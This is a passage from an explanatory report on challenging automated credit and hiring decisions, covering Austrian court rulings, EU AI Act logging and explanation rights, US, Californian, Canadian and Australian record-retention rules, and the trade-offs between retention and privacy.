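Within two weeks, the data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade body for credit bureaus, warning that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that the answer must concern the individual's own case. Bureaus that claimed a trade secret would have to show the material to the authority, and could be fined for failing to cooperate.

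In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling in a separate dispute, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. A credit bureau had answered a man's request with three pages and denied making automated decisions. The proceedings showed that the bureau had given companies scores for him in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good credit. The bureau claimed a trade secret but did not say which information was secret, and did not submit the material despite the court's repeated requests. The court gave the bureau four weeks to provide a proper explanation, almost six and a half years after the man had complained.

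A later ruling makes such explanations harder to obtain. Austria's highest administrative court held that the right to an explanation depends on a specific automated decision that significantly affected the person, and that the mere possibility of one is not enough (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and a poor score could lead it to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The data protection authority ordered the credit bureau to explain its logic, and a lower court dismissed the bureau's appeal without establishing that any such refusal took place. The higher court therefore set aside the lower court's judgment.

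The man needs evidence from one company to get an explanation from another. The bureau has a record that someone requested his score, but the shop has the record of what it did next. If the shop had stated in its notice that it refused payment by invoice because of a score from that bureau, he would have had the evidence. This is a strong practical reason to record where a score goes and to name its source in the notice.

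On the same day, the court ruled that general economic statistics used to calculate a score are not personal data, even if they help produce a figure about one person. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* notes that the court left open whether a bureau must disclose such statistics when explaining its logic. An affected person may therefore be able to get a copy of her score and her own data, but not the district average that lowered the score. A reviewer would need that average to recalculate the score.

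### For and against showing comparison cases

Comparison cases are worth showing mainly because they can expose a false account of the method, as in the example of the first name. They can also reveal unequal treatment outside the model. If the bank refused Berg at 0.64 and approved a man with the same score and the same missed payments, an officer may have made an exception for him, which no explanation of the model would reveal.

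Privacy is the main argument against showing the affected person real cases for comparison. The factors in CK's case included date of birth, address and sex, which together will often identify one person even without a name. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that real people with similar data but a different outcome would be a reasonable comparison, but they prefer counterfactuals, which are invented cases, because of the privacy risk. Invented cases don't expose anyone's data, but they show only how the model would respond, not how the bank treated its actual customers.

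A single comparison can also mislead. With a threshold of 0.60, the bank will refuse an applicant who scores 0.61 and approve one who scores 0.59, even though the two may be almost identical. Some sharp differences are justified, such as refusing a 17-year-old a loan that an 18-year-old would get. An applicant who sees only one similar applicant who was approved may conclude that the bank was unfair when it applied a reasonable rule consistently.

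Showing the cases to a reviewer rather than the applicant avoids most of the privacy problem, and the reviewer should choose them at random so that the company can't pick only cases that fit the disclosed formula. If the formula is wrong for one person in ten, 25 random cases have a 93 per cent chance of including at least one mismatch, but the chance falls to 22 per cent if it is wrong for one in a hundred. Checking 100 cases would raise that 22 per cent to only 63 per cent. The expert's minimum of 25 would therefore probably expose an invented formula, but could easily miss a rare exception.

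### Evidence that an explanation does not supply

The EU court sees the explanation as a means of contesting the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues consider standard explanations too weak for this and propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade decision makers by their own standards. One is a wrong feature value, as in Berg's case. The others are disagreement between equally good models and relevant facts missing from the model's inputs.

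To measure disagreement, the bank could train 100 models with the same data and procedure, varying only choices such as the random seed. Suppose the credit file is right, and 70 of the models refuse Berg while 30 approve her. Only one answer can be correct by the bank's standards, so either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong about her. A model drawn at random from this group therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this in general form:

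P(wrong) ≥ min(share refusing, share approving)

The result assumes that Berg's data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the rest. They want people to be told this figure. The figure would not entitle her to the loan, since most of the models refused her, but it would be a good reason for an officer to look at her application properly. The bank would have to store the 100 results with her record or archive all the models, and for a model with 20 features, either would take little storage.

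People need a separate way to submit facts that the model did not use. In an example from the paper, a student accused of cheating produces drafts and handwritten notes that show how the essay developed. Berg might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, which the bank's model has no feature for. The short account should include where to send such evidence, and the case file should record whether anyone with the power to change the decision read it.

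Freiesleben and colleagues also propose "what-if" access, which lets people enter corrected data and see the result. This would help Berg show that her own credit file changes the outcome. But it conflicts with secrecy, because someone could work out a simple scorecard by changing one factor at a time. Freiesleben and colleagues would limit access to a set of relevant inputs. The bank could also allow, say, 20 tries per refusal and leave wider testing to an expert under a duty of confidentiality.

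### Whether fuller information helps people in practice

No study appears to have measured whether fuller decision records change the outcome of real appeals, and research on designing such records provides little evidence on this. Brandes did not test the ten questions on readers, and the people who praised Huynh and colleagues' explanations worked for a credit agency or in school admissions. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on proofs and examples. They also say it is widely agreed that researchers have neglected contestability, especially its technical side.

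A study could help fill this gap by separately measuring whether people understand the explanation of a decision, whether they find an error in it, and whether the decision maker then corrects the decision. Asking volunteers to rate the explanation of an invented decision would not be enough, because they can find it clear and fair without noticing that it describes the wrong person.

Berg's bank could run such a study on its letters. Suppose it refuses 1,000 applications a day and randomly sends half of these applicants the old letter and half the new one. If one refusal in 400 is based on a stranger's credit file, 30 days would produce about 75 such cases, or about 37 in each group. If 10% of those people spotted the error and complained after reading the old letter, and 40% did after reading the new one, the bank would receive about four valid complaints from the first group and 15 from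 the second. It would also have to count unfounded complaints, because a longer letter could produce more of them.

To know how many errors people had missed, the bank would have to compare the dates of birth in all 30,000 cases itself. It would then have to correct every wrong decision, including those nobody had complained about.

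## What the law and standards require, and how long records are kept

Anna Berg complained within weeks of her refusal, while her bank still had all its records of the decision. Other people take longer, sometimes because they don't learn of a mistake until much later. Most laws require an organisation to keep only parts of a decision record, and the required retention period can end before someone complains.

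### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services such as credit. The provider is the company that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*.

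The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications to the system, to the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article doesn't mention appeals by individuals. A bank could arguably satisfy it by logging error rates, unusual inputs and software updates, without recording whose credit file the system used for Berg.

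Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. These details would help someone wrongly matched begin to find out what happened, but the article has no equivalent list for decisions about loans, jobs or benefits.

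Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires, so a different period may apply to Berg's. Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after its release. An authority could therefore read how a system was supposed to work long after the log of its decision on one applicant had been deleted.

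Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies to most stand-alone high-risk systems. If a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision significantly affects someone, that person has a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The online guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right applies even if a human helped make the decision. Article 86 sets no retention period, so deployers have to work out what they will need to explain a decision later.

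### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

None of these logging duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays with technical standards and national authorities. The Commission had wanted the starting date to depend on when it confirmed that standards were available, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

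Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the Omnibus did not postpone it. It is doubtful whether anyone can use the right it grants yet, because that right covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

Older systems are also exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly. If a company first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027, employers can keep buying and using it under this exemption, and a person it rejects in 2031 might have no right to an explanation under the Act and no log for a reviewer to read. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

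### Two standards on logging

Two standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems, and EN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that European standards of this kind create a presumption of conformity, so a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers.

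According to Smith, neither standard was final in early June 2026. The European standard is still a draft, which went out for comment on 28 May, according to CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026). The cover page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) warns against referring to the draft as a European Standard. The status of the international standard is less clear. DIN, the German standards body, cites it in *Artificial intelligence* as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", the form used for a published standard, but lists its European version as a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still lists the international text as a final draft.

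Like Article 12, the European draft groups the events to log under hazards, substantial modifications, monitoring after release, and monitoring by the deployer. It has clauses on retention and privacy, but no heading for complaints by individuals.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, describes an earlier draft of the international standard. That draft called for logs during normal operation, automated checks and human intervention, but did not set a fixed format. Much of the information it listed concerned faults, such as error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. Even a complete log built around faults might not help Berg, because her bank received the stranger's credit file, scored it and applied the threshold as designed, without producing an error code.

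### Credit records in the United States

The US rule on credit applications takes an older approach and is more useful to a person like Berg. It is part of Regulation B, which implements the federal law against credit discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires a lender to keep a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. The lender must also keep any other recorded information it used to evaluate her, the notice, the specific reasons for a refusal and any written allegation she makes that the lender broke the rules. A similar duty covers adverse decisions on existing accounts, such as the cut to Berg's card limit.

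If a lender enters details from a written application into a software system that decides on those details alone, the official commentary allows the lender to keep only the details entered, without the application itself. An applicant whose income a clerk had mistyped would then need her own copy of the form or payslip to prove the error.

The regulation does not name the model version or the threshold, though a reviewer could argue that both are recorded information used in the evaluation. The regulation is more explicit about marketing. A lender that sends credit offers to selected people must keep the list of criteria it used to select them.

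### Hiring records in California

California has a longer period for employment records. Its civil rights regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the National Law Review. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) confirms that employers must keep records for at least four years, up from two. Under the California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), the period starts when the record is made or when the employer makes the decision, whichever is later. If software scores an application on 1 March 2026 and the employer rejects it on 20 May, the employer must keep the score until 20 May 2030.

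The duty covers selection criteria and "automated-decision system data", which includes the data the system used, the results it produced and any data used to develop or customise it for that employer. It applies to employers with five or more staff, and the definition of employer includes agents who screen applicants on an employer's behalf. The text does not mention the model file or its version, so an employer could keep every input and score for four years and still be unable to replay a decision.

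Employers also have a reason to keep evidence of bias testing, because the quality and results of any tests, or the lack of testing, are relevant in a discrimination claim.

### Public bodies in Canada and Australia

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal institutions to document the decisions of their automated systems and keep the data traceable. It sets no retention period, leaving retention and disposal to other directives.

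Canada's directive has the strongest rule on software of those compared here. If a department uses a supplier's proprietary product, the supplier must deliver every released version and the department must safeguard them. The government must also keep the right to test those versions for an audit, investigation or court case. A department that followed this rule would not lose the ability to replay a decision just because the supplier withdrew an old model. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to increase transparency and strengthen testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

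Australian guidance covers individual cases in more detail. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making: Better Practice Guide* (2025) recommends that systems automatically generate an audit trail of the whole path to a decision, showing how the rules applied to the facts. The trail should record changes to the software and the law, and link each stage to a person with the authority to act. Staff should be able to edit the statement of reasons to make it clearer, but no user should be able to alter the trail. A letter can leave out a complex calculation if the trail contains it and the recipient can ask to see it.

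The guide also recommends that agencies record how officials reasoned when they used discretion, and that they keep old versions of the rules in working order where they may have to make backdated decisions. These recommendations cover many of the things that Deloitte could not find in the system for penalising job seekers. But agencies do not have to follow the guide's checklist.

### A complaint in the eighth month

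Suppose a shop chain in the EU uses a new recruitment tool after the AI Act's logging duties have started.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | The tool scores Lena Vogt's application below the cutoff, and the chain rejects it |
| 3 May | The supplier fixes a fault that made the tool misread dates on some CVs |
| 10 July | The log is six months old, and the chain deletes it |
| 15 August | Vogt reads about the fault in a newspaper |
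| 22 August | She complains |

Vogt suspects that the tool wrongly recorded a 14-month gap in her career. Her CV can show that there was no gap, but only the log might have shown that the tool recorded one. Running her CV through the repaired tool would produce a new score without explaining the old one.

The deletion was lawful if six months was an appropriate period for the tool's purpose. The chain could argue that it had finished monitoring the tool for that period and that Article 12 requires nothing more. Vogt could reply that the tool's purpose is to make decisions about people, so a period that ends before they are likely to discover a mistake is too short. No court has chosen between these readings because the duty does not apply yet.

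She could ask for an explanation under Article 86. The chain could tell her that software had ranked the applications and that hers fell below the cutoff, but it could no longer find out how the tool had read her dates. Her right of access under data protection law would not help either, because it covers only data the chain still has.

The outcome would depend heavily on which rule covered her case. The table shows what a reviewer could expect to find in the eighth month after a comparable decision.

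| Rule | What should still exist | Until | Model or rule version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Possibly nothing | Month 6 at least | Not named |
| Regulation B, consumer credit | Data entered, notice and reasons | Month 25 | Not named |
| California, employment | Inputs, results and selection criteria | Month 48 | Criteria named, model version not |
| Canada, federal decisions | Documentation of the decision and traceable data | Set by other directives | Every released version of a supplier's software |
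| Australia, if the agency follows the guide | The full audit trail | Guide refers agencies to archives law | Old rules, where backdated decisions need them |

### The case for deleting

The GDPR, by contrast, limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and organisations may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. The mere possibility of a future complaint is too broad a purpose, because it could justify keeping any record indefinitely.

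The longer a bank keeps records, the greater the risk to applicants. At 5,000 applications a day, Berg's bank would hold about 913,000 full records after six months, 3.8 million after 25 months and 7.3 million after four years. Each might contain a person's income, debts and address, and the records of requests to pause repayments would include sick notes. A single break-in could expose them all. Most applicants will never complain, so they bear this risk without using the protection the records offer. An organisation can also misuse the records it holds, as happened with the Dutch fraud list.

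Employers can also use detailed records to monitor employees. Berg can cite the nine seconds that user 317 spent on her case as evidence, but a manager could use the same data to rank officers by speed.

Europe and California have made opposite choices about keeping some personal data. The European Omnibus lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in AI systems, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. California requires employers to collect applicants' race, sex and national origin for record-keeping, and to preserve either the original documents or statistical summaries for four years. The European rule protects people better against misuse of their data, but the Californian rule leaves more evidence for someone trying to prove discrimination three years later.

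### Holds on contested cases

One way to reconcile the two is to delete records by default but suspend deletion when somebody disputes a decision. Regulation B requires a lender to keep the information until the matter ends if the lender knows that an enforcement agency is investigating it or receives notice of a lawsuit under the credit discrimination law. An ordinary letter of complaint does not extend the 25-month retention period.

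When a larger business applies for credit, the regulation requires the lender to keep the records for only 60 days. If the business asks in writing within that time for the reasons for the decision or for the records to be kept, the period extends to 12 months. Article 18 of the GDPR similarly lets people who need their data for a legal claim ask an organisation to restrict use of the data instead of deleting it. The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order the companies it supervises to retain data and documents, but only to check their compliance with the Act.

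A hold can't recover records that have already been deleted. In Vogt's case it would have come six weeks too late, so the normal retention period has to be longer than the time people realistically need to discover a problem and complain. The hold also has to cover more than the case file. For Berg, it would need to include the model version and settings, her earlier overdraft refusal and the request log at the credit bureau, a separate company.

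Keeping records only of contested cases would leave reviewers without the comparisons they need, because most of the people whose cases would be used for comparison never complain. The court's expert in the Austrian phone case wanted comparisons of this kind.

### Keeping less detail

An organisation can keep full records for some decisions and shorter ones for the rest. Solozobov's schema has tiers of this kind, based mainly on risk. For loans, the bank could also take account of the outcome and the record's age:

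| | First 25 months | After that, up to six years |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Full record | Score, threshold, versions and outcome |
| Approvals, random 1 in 20 | Full record | Deleted |
| Other approvals | Score, threshold, versions and outcome | Deleted |
| Contested decisions | Full record | Full record until the dispute ends |

If the bank refuses 1,000 of its 5,000 daily applications, it would add 1,200 full records a day, one for each refusal and 200 for approvals. After 25 months it would have about 913,000 full records, not counting disputes, the same number as if it had kept full records of all applications for six months. Refused applicants would have four times as long to complain, and reviewers would still have a random sample of approvals for comparison.

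This harms people whom the bank approved on bad terms. Someone who paid too much interest because of a stranger's credit file would usually find only a score and a threshold in the record. The shorter records kept after 25 months have the same problem for refusals. They would show that Berg scored 0.64, but not that the credit file belonged to a woman born in 1968.

The bank also has to be able to delete data without breaking the tamper evidence. If it computes each link in a hash chain directly from the full record, nobody can recheck that link after the record is deleted. It can instead compute the link from a cryptographic commitment to the personal data. It can later delete the data and the commitment's random number, keep the commitment, and still show that nobody has altered the rest of the chain.

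### Storing identities separately

A third safeguard is to keep names and other identifying details in a different system from the decisions. The decision record would identify the case as D-20417, and only a small team could look up the applicant's name. California similarly requires employers to keep records of employees' sex, race and national origin separate from the main personnel file. This keeps the information from managers who might otherwise see it while making personnel decisions.

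Replacing names with numbers can also protect staff. Case files could refer to user 317, while the personnel department kept the list of names and opened it only for a disputed decision or a disciplinary inquiry. Managers could still study the time spent on cases across a whole team, though in a team of three they would probably work out who user 317 was.

Separation would hide the mistake in Berg's case from auditors, because the evidence of it, two different dates of birth, was itself identifying information. An auditor who saw only the score, the missed payments and file 5590 would find nothing wrong. The bank could have its software compare the two dates when it makes the decision and write only "dates match: no" in the decision record. Auditors could then find the error in her case, and in others like it, without learning anyone's date of birth.
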